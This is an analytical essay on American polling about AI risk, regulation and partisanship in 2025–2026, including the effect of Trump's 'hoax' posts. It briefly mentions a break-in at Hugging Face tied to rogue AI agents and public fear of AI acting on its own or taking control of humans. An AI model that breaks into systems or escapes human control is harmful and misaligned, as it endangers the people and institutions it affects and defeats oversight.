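Some of the gap on extinction existed by the spring. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that early in 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That question did not name AI, so it isn't part of the same series. Nationally, concern about AI in particular rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, which is only slightly more than the sampling error (YouGov, 2025).

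Yet Republicans were among the most fearful when the question was worded differently. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* (2026), a survey from late February and early March, found that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, including 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters. "Taking control" may make people think of lost freedom as well as death, which could worry conservatives more. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. If opinion didn't change much between the two surveys, at least about one Republican in ten both liked AI and feared it would take control, since 58% and 53% add up to more than 100%.

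### Trends at Gallup and Quinnipiac

Polls by Gallup and Quinnipiac University suggest that Americans as a whole became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79% in the last year. But national concern on Pew's question stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 onwards.

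Gallup also found that Republicans were the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but that the share who did had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any group. This makes it harder to argue that Republicans were simply becoming more favourable to AI and the companies developing it.

Age may explain some of what looks like a party difference. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Young adults are more likely than older people to be Democrats, so growing concern among the young would raise Democratic concern even if party had no effect.

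Quinnipiac University (2026) put the same questions to national samples in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4, so people who previously had no opinion may account for much of the increase. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

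Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down the March answers by party. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs (78% to 61%) and to be "very concerned" about AI (49% to 28%). The 21-point gap in "very concerned" answers shrinks to 11 points if people who were "somewhat concerned" are included, because half of Republicans chose that answer. The parties therefore differed more in how strongly they felt than in whether they were worried at all. In daily life, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good, a difference that could be due to chance in a survey of 1,397 people.

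Two other surveys point to a rise among Democrats. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found in December 2025 that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years. It rose by 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, while the figure for Republicans was about 4 in 10, according to the AP poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The parties had been closer in 2025, when EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found a 13-point difference. (EPIC is an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago.)

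Some researchers have found little or no partisan divide. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) repeated a 2022 survey and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. They interviewed people in October, apparently in 2025, a few months after Pew found the parties equally worried. A survey taken when the parties' levels of worry cross will find no gap, even if both are changing quickly. Travis M., writing for the research website Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. That study asked about 16 issues, and averaging across many issues can hide a partisan difference on a few.

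### Which risks divided the parties in October 2026

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a more recent poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos. According to the version of the article in The Pulse of NH, Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling between 9 and 13 October. The table shows the percentage who saw a "high risk" of each outcome as AI grows.

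| Outcome | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73 | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Loss of many jobs | 65 | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| Greater economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

Most people in both parties see a high risk of hacking and job losses, though Democrats may still be more worried about jobs, as they were in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys. The break-in at Hugging Face may have helped make hacking a shared concern, since it was a real incident and neither party had an established position on rogue AI agents.

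The parties differed most on inequality, with a gap of 30 points. They disagreed about inequality long before AI, so people may be applying a view they already held. This fits the argument by Jacobson and colleagues that a new issue becomes partisan when people connect it to an old dispute. But in Fox News' December 2025 survey, more than 4 in 10 supporters of each party expected AI to widen income inequality. The parties may have moved apart in the following ten months, or the wording may explain the difference, since a Republican could expect AI to widen inequality a little without calling that a high risk.

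Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, though most Democrats did not see one. YouGov's September survey found a similar gap of 17 points between liberals and conservatives. On similar questions in 2023, conservatives were 3 points more worried than liberals in YouGov's data, and Trump's voters were 10 points more likely than Biden's to think AI threatened humanity in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May.

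The parties disagreed about AI's benefits to a similar extent. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (42% to 29%) and that America would dominate the technology (41% to 25%). Hardly anyone in either party saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs. Overall, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society.

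These gaps are small compared with the one over Trump's handling of AI. Among Republicans, 80% of those who identified with his MAGA movement and 49% of the rest approved of it, or roughly two-thirds of the party. At most 8% of Democrats approved. The gap was about 60 points on Trump and 16 on extinction, which suggests that most people did not answer questions about AI's dangers simply by siding with or against the president.

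### What the timing rules out

Pew finished its 2026 survey before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The survey also came before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote his "hoax" posts, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their ban, so none of these events can have caused the 20-point swing. They could have widened or narrowed the gap since then, and polls from the weeks around the posts are better suited to testing that. YouGov's 2026 figures are weaker evidence of when liberal concern rose, because it could have risen at any point between 2023 and September 2026.

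Earlier statements and decisions by politicians could still have contributed. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order soon after taking office and then supported the industry against state regulators. Democratic concern began to rise in Pew's data only after his return, which is consistent with people reacting against the other party. The timing fits less well with the idea that Republicans were following Trump. Some of the decline in Republican concern may have come before he took office, and it had almost stopped by June 2025, although he kept promoting AI.

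Much the same pattern could arise if people feel better about where the country is heading when their own party holds the White House. That mood could affect their answers about AI even if they have never heard a politician discuss it. A Democrat was president during all four surveys that found Republicans more worried, and a Republican was president during both surveys since. Worry about the budget deficit followed the same pattern in John Zaller's example. But a general change of mood should also have made Republicans more hopeful about jobs, and they barely became more hopeful.

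Voters may also have influenced politicians. Most liberal Democrats were already more concerned than excited about AI when Sanders proposed his ban, and conservative Republicans had become much less concerned by the time Trump called the danger a hoax. Both men were therefore saying what many on their own side were already inclined to believe. A series of party averages is equally consistent with politicians leading opinion or following it.

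### Changed minds and changed parties

The 10-point rise among Democrats is a net figure. It could mean that 10% of Democrats became mainly concerned and nobody else changed their minds, or that 25% became mainly concerned and 15% stopped being so. The difference matters for persuasion, because the second case would mean that many people hold weak opinions. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so some of the same people may have answered in several years, but its series compares whole samples rather than individuals.

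Party switching alone could even produce the whole swing. Suppose that each party has 45 supporters out of every 100 adults, and that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats are worried, as in 2023. Then 4.5 worried Republicans become Democrats, and 4.5 unworried Democrats become Republicans:

Republicans: (26.55 − 4.5) ÷ 45 = 49% worried

Democrats: (20.7 + 4.5) ÷ 45 = 56% worried

These are the 2026 figures. An exchange that large is unlikely, because a tenth of each party's voters would have to switch and their views of AI would have to match their new party's almost perfectly. A smaller exchange could explain part of the swing, even if voters switched for reasons other than AI. For example, Fox News' survey of early 2026 found that men under 45 were among the voters most likely to find AI useful. If such men joined the Republicans over the economy or immigration, average concern among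 Republicans would fall.

Pollsters can reduce this problem by grouping people by the party they named in an earlier answer. YouGov already weights its polls using how panellists described their party around November 2024. It could also report results by that earlier party, so that later switching would not affect the comparison. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks in each poll whether people generally consider themselves Republican, Democratic, independent "or what", so each group's membership can change between surveys.

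Interviewing the same people again is the most direct solution. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 93% of the people it had interviewed in the spring. Its report, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, found that opposition to data centres rose between the two rounds while broader views of AI were stable. But the interviews began in 2026, probably after most of the swing in Pew's data.

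## Surveys of what voters want government to do

Most supporters of both parties want the government to do more about AI, even though Democrats are now more worried about it than Republicans. How far they agree beyond that depends on a proposal's downsides and whether the pollster mentions them.

### Whether government has done too little

The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters who thought the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers surveys of 1,330 adults in February–March and 1,320 in June–July.

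| Answer | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 77 | 80 | 53 | 58 |
| About the right amount | 13 | 12 | 38 | 31 |
| Too much | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The partisan gap on "too little" was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer. Almost nobody in either party thought the government had done too much, so the disagreement was between "too little" and "about the right amount". Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI, so a Republican who opposes new rules could reasonably have chosen "about the right amount", and some of the 31% who did may be opponents of regulation rather than people content with the existing rules.

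Demand for regulation may have grown slightly. The overall share saying "too little" rose by 2.5 points between the surveys, which could be chance, and by 3.4 points among people interviewed twice, which is just within the margin of error. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a larger rise over a longer period, from 69% of adults saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

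People who are hopeful about AI often want more rules too. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive still thought the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative effect. The 43% figure is rough because only 84 people were that optimistic.

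In the spring, Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and Annenberg concluded that AI was less polarised than other issues.

In the spring edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the gap was 66 points on lowering prescription drug prices and 74 to 79 points on the other six issues. Voters evidently agree much more on whether AI needs regulating than on which politician would regulate it well.

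Voters have weaker views on which level of government should lead. In the same survey, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure, with little difference between the parties. This may not mean that voters support federal preemption of state laws, because the results differed when Fox News offered more answers in December 2025. Voters in that poll split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), and only 11% chose the president.

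### Shared aims and different priorities

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that began on 24 September, the day after Sanders and Casar introduced their ban. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. The parties differed more on the speed of development, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast.

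Hardly anyone argues that AI should be outside human control, and the question mentioned no downside to preventing it. Trump could agree with that aim, since he had told the United Nations two days earlier that "we have to be careful". The question about pace is closer to the real dispute, because people who think AI is developing too fast have a reason to want it slowed.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to grow the economy and compete with countries such as China, while Democrats put more weight on the environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

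In a May survey by Fox News (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of innovation. But about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about the same share of Republicans wanted it to act independently. Amodei's plan and the Sanders and Casar bill rely on international agreements to stop other countries from catching up, so Republicans who support the aim may still reject the method.

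Limits on data centres are easier to agree on, and local ones don't require anyone to trust China. About 60% of voters supported data centre limits regardless of party in an AP poll that Common Dreams reported in September.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 September, shows that the agreement weakens when people have to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it. Overall, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. The Blaze reports that Harris's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump's were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

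CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Opinions did not closely follow party lines.

These results are compatible, because someone who wants development to continue more slowly could have chosen either "pause" or "continue" in Politico's poll. Depending on which they chose, the 48% may overstate support for a real halt, or the 31% may overstate support for carrying on at full speed. The CBS result suggests that many people hold this middle position, which is closer to Amodei's proposal than to a ban.

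### Support for banning superintelligence

Support for a ban looks much higher in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling and advocacy group. In that poll, 68% of voters backed Sanders and Casar's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party supporters, and 63% of Republicans. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the result on 10 September, after the two lawmakers announced the bill but before they introduced it with a narrower definition of superintelligence.

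Politico's poll a few days later found 48% support for a pause alone, less than the earlier poll found for a pause plus a permanent ban. It would be strange if the public really preferred the stricter policy. The two polls sampled different groups, since Politico included adults who don't vote, and 22% of its respondents gave no opinion. How the policy was described probably matters too. Few people have a use for superintelligence, so they may feel they would lose nothing if it were banned, whereas pausing AI development could affect products they already use.

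The bill also combines a permanent ban with safety rules and a new regulator, so a voter might support it for the rules or the regulator without wanting the ban. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. A poll would better measure support for the ban if it asked about each part of the bill separately and included the main objection, that China might build superintelligence first.

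Voters can also approve of a policy without expecting it to work. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that most Democrats and independents shared this doubt, while Republicans were divided.

### How one-sided questions overstate agreement

A one-sided question describes a policy's benefits but not its drawbacks. Suppose 55% of Democrats want strict AI rules whatever the drawbacks, and another 20% want them only if the United States keeps its lead over China. Among Republicans, each of these groups is 35%.

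| Question | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support strict rules? | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Do you support strict rules even if China takes the lead? | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

Everyone holds the same opinion in both rows. The first question combines firm and conditional supporters, and the Republicans in this example include more conditional supporters.

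Even a question with two options can favour one of them. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, according to Time. Respondents were told that the careful approach would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave anyone worried about national security a strong reason to choose it. The only benefit given for speed was being the first country to get extremely powerful AI.

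The same month, a conservative polling project, America's New Majority Project, raised the opposite concern in *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). About two-thirds of Americans preferred policies that limited rapid AI development, but 14% of respondents switched to favouring rapid development after a question about China becoming the world leader. Even if all of them had previously preferred limits, a majority of about 53% would still have done so. Both sponsors had an interest in their results, though that doesn't make either set of answers false.

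Mentioning China does not always divide the parties. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was chosen by 43% and strict rules by 33%, while 23% were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation (48% to 42%), though a difference that small could be due to chance.

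Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found that a majority wanted stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. Several polls therefore show support for regulation despite the risk of falling behind China, but the level of support varies too much between polls for any single percentage to represent the public's view.

### Beliefs about jobs and the policies that follow

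People's ideas about who gains and loses from AI may explain some of their policy preferences. Borwein and colleagues asked Americans and Canadians whether AI would help workers or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring and prices. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint of their article in Public Opinion Quarterly, describes the survey.

The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers to many questions. For example, if people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect lower wages and less hiring, the method can put them in one group. Magistro (2026) names the four resulting groups in *Mapping the Mindsets*.

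- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable.
- Substituters think it will replace them.
- Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects its promoters promise.
- Uncertains have not decided what it will do.

The first two groups differ most clearly on policy. Substituters were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration, all of which might protect existing jobs. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt. Dolan lists education and retraining among the policies that appeal to optimists.

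Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024), in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, reported that American Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic. Polls from 2026, in which Democrats are more worried about jobs, would suggest the opposite. The likely reason for the difference is that the team did its survey in November 2023, when Republicans were still the more worried party. The link between party and belief has probably weakened or reversed since then. Beliefs could well still be linked to policy preferences, though, because someone who expects AI to replace workers has a reason to restrict it whichever party they support.

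But beliefs about jobs can't explain all of the current gap between the parties over regulation. In Pew's June survey, Republicans were only 7 points less likely than Democrats to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, they were 22 points less likely to think the government had done too little. Many Republicans seem to expect job losses without wanting more federal regulation, perhaps because they distrust regulation generally.

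Magistro and colleagues also suggested how politicians could change the link between party and views of AI. A Republican leader could present automation as an alternative to immigrant labour, as Quebec's Parti Québécois had proposed. Voters who feared that AI threatened their jobs might then see it as a way to reduce immigration.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure people's priorities without asking them directly whether they supported regulation. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. The experiment included 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

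1. Each person read a short, balanced passage on the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.
2. They then saw two proposals for regulating it. Each aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.
3. They chose one proposal and rated both from 1 to 7.
4. They did this three times for each subject, making nine choices in all.

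The features varied at random, so the researchers could measure each one's effect by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect.

The 12-point figure understates the preference in a direct contest, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In those pairs, the aim could not affect the choice. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

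0.56 = (0.43 × 0.50) + (0.57 × *p*)

This gives *p* ≈ 0.61, meaning that about six in ten choices favoured safety over innovation. This is a clear majority, but smaller than the eight in ten who chose careful development in Fox News' poll that month.

Americans were among those who most strongly preferred safety, and they preferred rules set by governments to rules set by companies. They had no clear preference between national and international regulation. There could be a partisan split behind this result, like the one Fox News found, since opposite preferences of similar strength would cancel out. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while people in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

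Left-right ideology made no difference to any of these choices, but people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. This suggests that if one party's supporters come to see less risk, they may also become less willing to put safety first. However, the experiment varied the proposals, not people's beliefs about risk, so it can't show that changing those beliefs would change their preferences.

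The result on ideology is limited evidence about American politics. The researchers measured ideology with questions about income inequality, public ownership and government responsibility, and pooled respondents from all seven countries. An American can be on the right by that measure without supporting Trump. The proposals also did not mention superintelligence or losing a race with China, the subjects most likely to divide the American parties.

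### How much AI matters to voters

Politicians have little reason to act on a preference that doesn't affect votes. In the survey Jain describes, from late May and early June, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them, 25% of all voters, did not name AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did.

Only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked AI among their top two issues (2 ÷ 27). Since 6% of all voters ranked it there, about 5% of everyone else did (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these estimates rough, but fear of extinction seems to have had surprisingly little effect on whether people treated AI as a leading issue. Voters who thought extinction likely may think it is far off, or that politicians can't prevent it. They may also have answered a question about a remote possibility without much thought.

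Jain argues that voters will treat the danger as theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives, and compares AI to abortion. Before *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was overturned, polls showed that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. An AI disaster could have a similar effect. However, the poll preceded the attack on Hugging Face, and AI still ranked well behind the economy when Pew asked voters about the midterms.

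Neither party has won much trust on AI, and the apparent advantage of one over the other depends partly on whether voters can reject both. In April, Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In AP-NORC's September poll, which let people choose neither party, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more.

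Other polls found similar doubts. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them.

Trump's unpopularity on AI has not given the Democrats a clear advantage. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI and 31% approved. His approval on AI was close to his overall rating of 34% in Pew's July survey. Many respondents may therefore have been judging Trump in general.

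The midterm results are weak evidence of what voters want government to do about AI. Democrats won the House in November, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other reasons to be dissatisfied. Candidates from both parties campaigned against data centres, so voting against a candidate did not necessarily mean supporting the other party's AI policy. Stronger evidence would come from interviewing the same voters before and after the election, or from comparing similar districts where the candidates took different positions on AI.

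## Opinion before and after the president's "hoax" posts of September 2026

In posts on 14 September 2026, Trump called AI catastrophe a hoax, taking a clear position on a subject that divided his own voters. Seven weeks earlier, 56% of Republicans had told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. If people follow their party's leader, Republican concern should have dropped soon after the posts, which makes the posts a natural test of how much a president's words affect public opinion.

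No pollster seems to have published results by party for the same question about AI risk asked shortly before and shortly after the posts. Existing polls make a collapse in Republican concern unlikely, but they could easily have missed a fall of 5 points.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would use two polls in which the same company asked the same question of the same kind of sample, one in the week or two before the posts and one in the week or two after. It would also need a few earlier polls to show whether opinion was already changing.

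Even small changes to a question can matter. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist on 9–11 May, people could answer that AI was moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly, and 71% chose "too fast". Three weeks later, YouGov asked whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly and also accepted "don't know", which 12% chose. The share answering "too quickly" was 65%. That looks like a 6-point fall in concern, but it disappears if the people without an opinion are left out:

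65 ÷ (65 + 22 + 1) ≈ 74%

The polls being compared must also cover the same population. One set of tables from YouGov's poll of 18–21 September (YouGov, 2026) covers only registered voters (1,401 of them), whereas YouGov's spring and summer figures cover all adult citizens. Someone who compared the two could mistake a difference between registered and unregistered citizens for a change in opinion.

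### The Economist/YouGov polls

YouGov's weekly poll for The Economist comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because YouGov included questions about AI several times in 2026. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose the most worried answer.

| Dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap (Republican minus Democratic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May | AI is moving too fast | 77 | 69 | 68 | −9 |
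| 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 59 | 66 | −5 |
| 25–27 July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68 | 65 | 56 | −12 |
| 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 45 | 29 | −24 |

The September figures, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), come from a different survey question than the earlier ones, so the doubling of the partisan gap in the last column may not reflect a change in opinion after the posts. A person can think AI is advancing too quickly without calling its risks very serious, and Republicans may be more likely than Democrats to hold that milder view.

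Quinnipiac University's March poll suggests that much of the partisan gap existed before the president's posts, since 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were already "very concerned" about AI. YouGov's September figures, collected after the posts, were similar at 53% and 29%. The two polls used different questions and methods, so this comparison can't rule out a change of several points.

The May and June results also differ less than they seem to. If we exclude people without an opinion from the June figures in YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), about 77% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. These shares are almost exactly the same as the May figures in YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026).

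YouGov seems to have repeated its question about the pace of AI exactly in June and July, but both polls came before the posts. According to YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026), the share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell by 10 points to 56% between the two polls, while the share fell by 3 points among Democrats and rose by 6 among independents. If YouGov had skipped the July poll and asked again in late September, the same 56% among Republicans would have looked like a 10-point effect of the posts.

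The July poll also began four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The overall share of people who thought AI was moving too fast went from 65% to 63%, although one would expect that news to raise it. Perhaps few people had heard about the attack by then. It became a much bigger political story in September.

Some other questions would make good baselines if pollsters asked them again. In the June poll, YouGov showed people a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom it didn't name, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Of those polled, 22% agreed, 50% disagreed and 28% weren't sure. The claim is close to the prediction that Trump called a hoax. Half the public already rejected that prediction in its starkest form, so there may have been fewer people left for the posts to persuade than the argument over them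 suggests.

A Fox News poll from 28 February to 2 March provides an even better baseline for Trump's core supporters. It found that 61% of MAGA supporters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. If Republicans follow Trump, concern should fall most in this group, and it was high enough to fall substantially.

YouGov kept asking about AI in the autumn, but its wording sometimes changed. On 5 November it asked *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), whereas the June poll covered AI's effects on the economy.

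### How small a change these polls could detect

Suppose YouGov had asked the pace question again on 18–21 September. About 28% of American adults call themselves Republicans, so a poll of 1,600 people includes about 450 of them. For a share near 50%, the margin of error on 450 people is about 4.6 points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is:

√(4.6² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.5 points

Republican concern could therefore fall by 5 points, or one Republican in twenty, and the result would be indistinguishable from chance.

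The real margin is wider because of weighting, which makes the result depend more heavily on some respondents than on others. A simple random sample of 1,549 would have a margin of about 2.5 points, but YouGov gave 3.5 for its May poll of that size, or 1.4 times as much. If the same applies to Republicans:

6.5 × 1.4 ≈ 9 points

The 10-point Republican fall between June and July only just exceeds this. It is also the largest of the changes in the three political groups, and the largest of several changes is the most likely to be partly due to chance. The fall may well be real, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

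The gap between the parties widened by 7 points between June and July, but the margin of error on a change in that gap is about 13 points, so the widening could easily be chance.

These limits matter because a few posts are likely to have a small effect. Many Republicans would not have heard about them. If half did, and one in ten of those stopped worrying, Republican concern would fall by 5 points. In the earlier invented example of John Zaller's model, it fell by 14 points when no prominent Republican disagreed with the president and by about 10 when some did. A pair of YouGov polls would probably detect the 14-point fall but might miss the 10-point one.

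To bring the margin of error down to 5 points, each poll would need about 1,500 Republicans, and so more than 5,000 adults in total. Even then, a real 5-point fall would be statistically significant only about half the time, because the estimated fall is as likely to be smaller than 5 points as larger.

One cheaper option is weekly polling. YouGov could have asked the same question every week and combined four polls on each side of the posts. That would have given about 1,800 Republicans in each period, with a margin of error just under 5 points. But the four weeks after the posts would have included many other events.

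The alternative is to interview the same people twice. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys on data centres, this cut the margin of error on the change from about 5 points to 3.5. A similar reduction would bring YouGov's 9-point margin down to a little over 6. Annenberg finished its second round on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so a third round would measure the combined effect of the attack, the companies' warnings and Trump's posts. That would be valuable, but it would not isolate the effect of the posts.

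### Polls from the days around the posts

CBS News interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, starting two days after the posts, and found that opinions did not closely follow party lines. Whether people expected AI to take jobs predicted their pessimism about its other effects better than party did. This is some evidence against a rapid shift, because party should have become a better predictor if Republicans had quickly adopted Trump's position. The evidence is not strong, since the parties would still overlap heavily after a shift of a few points.

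Politico's pollster, Public First, surveyed people on 13–15 September, The Blaze reported. Comparing answers from the 13th with those from the 15th would keep the question and pollster the same. But if a third of the 2,064 respondents were Trump voters and the interviews were spread evenly, each day would include only about 230 Trump voters, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points even before weighting. People who answer a survey at once may also differ from those who take two days, and Trump had already called those raising the alarm "negative forces" on the 13th.

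AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development in its poll of 24–28 September, but comparing the results with YouGov's from July is not a safe way to measure change. The share saying AI was developing too fast would have gone from 56% to 54% among Republicans and from 68% to 76% among Democrats, which would suggest that Democrats reacted against Trump while Republicans ignored him. But the national share would have fallen. It was 71% among people with an opinion in YouGov's July poll, and the Los Angeles Times reported that it was 64% among all adults in AP-NORC's, where almost everyone gave an opinion. The public would therefore have become less worried about AI during a month of warnings, while YouGov's own September headline was that concerns were rising quickly. A difference between the two pollsters is a likelier explanation, and it is as large as the changes the comparison is meant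 to detect.

The AP-NORC result still limits how large any fall among Republicans could have been. A difference of 6 or 7 points between pollsters could hide a modest drop, but could hardly hide one of 20 points. Two weeks after the president dismissed the danger, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast.

### Other causes in the same weeks

Even perfect polls from before and after the posts could not separate the posts' effect from that of other events at the time. The heads of three AI companies had just called for a slower pace, share prices fell on the day of the posts, and news of the Hugging Face attack was still spreading. These events probably made people in both parties more worried. If they raised Republican concern by 8 points and the posts lowered it by 8, the polls would show no change and the posts would seem to have had no effect.

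One way around this is to use Democrats as a comparison group. If the warnings and the market affected both parties equally, subtracting the change among Democrats from the change among Republicans would remove their effect:

(Republicans after − Republicans before) − (Democrats after − Democrats before)

For June and July, when there were no "hoax" posts, this method gives −10 − (−3) = −7 points. An estimate for September would have to be considerably larger to be convincing. The method also assumes that Democrats did not respond to Trump. If his posts made them more worried, the result would combine their reaction against him with any tendency of Republicans to follow him.

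By October, other events could also have changed opinion. Pointer (2026) reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The White House had also reached a voluntary accord with the major AI companies, which provides for reviews by the companies themselves and by outsiders. According to ABC News, Trump called the accord a "constitution" for the companies to police themselves. The cancelled release probably made people more worried, while the accord may have reassured those who trust Trump. The October finding that 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction therefore can't show how the September posts affected opinion.

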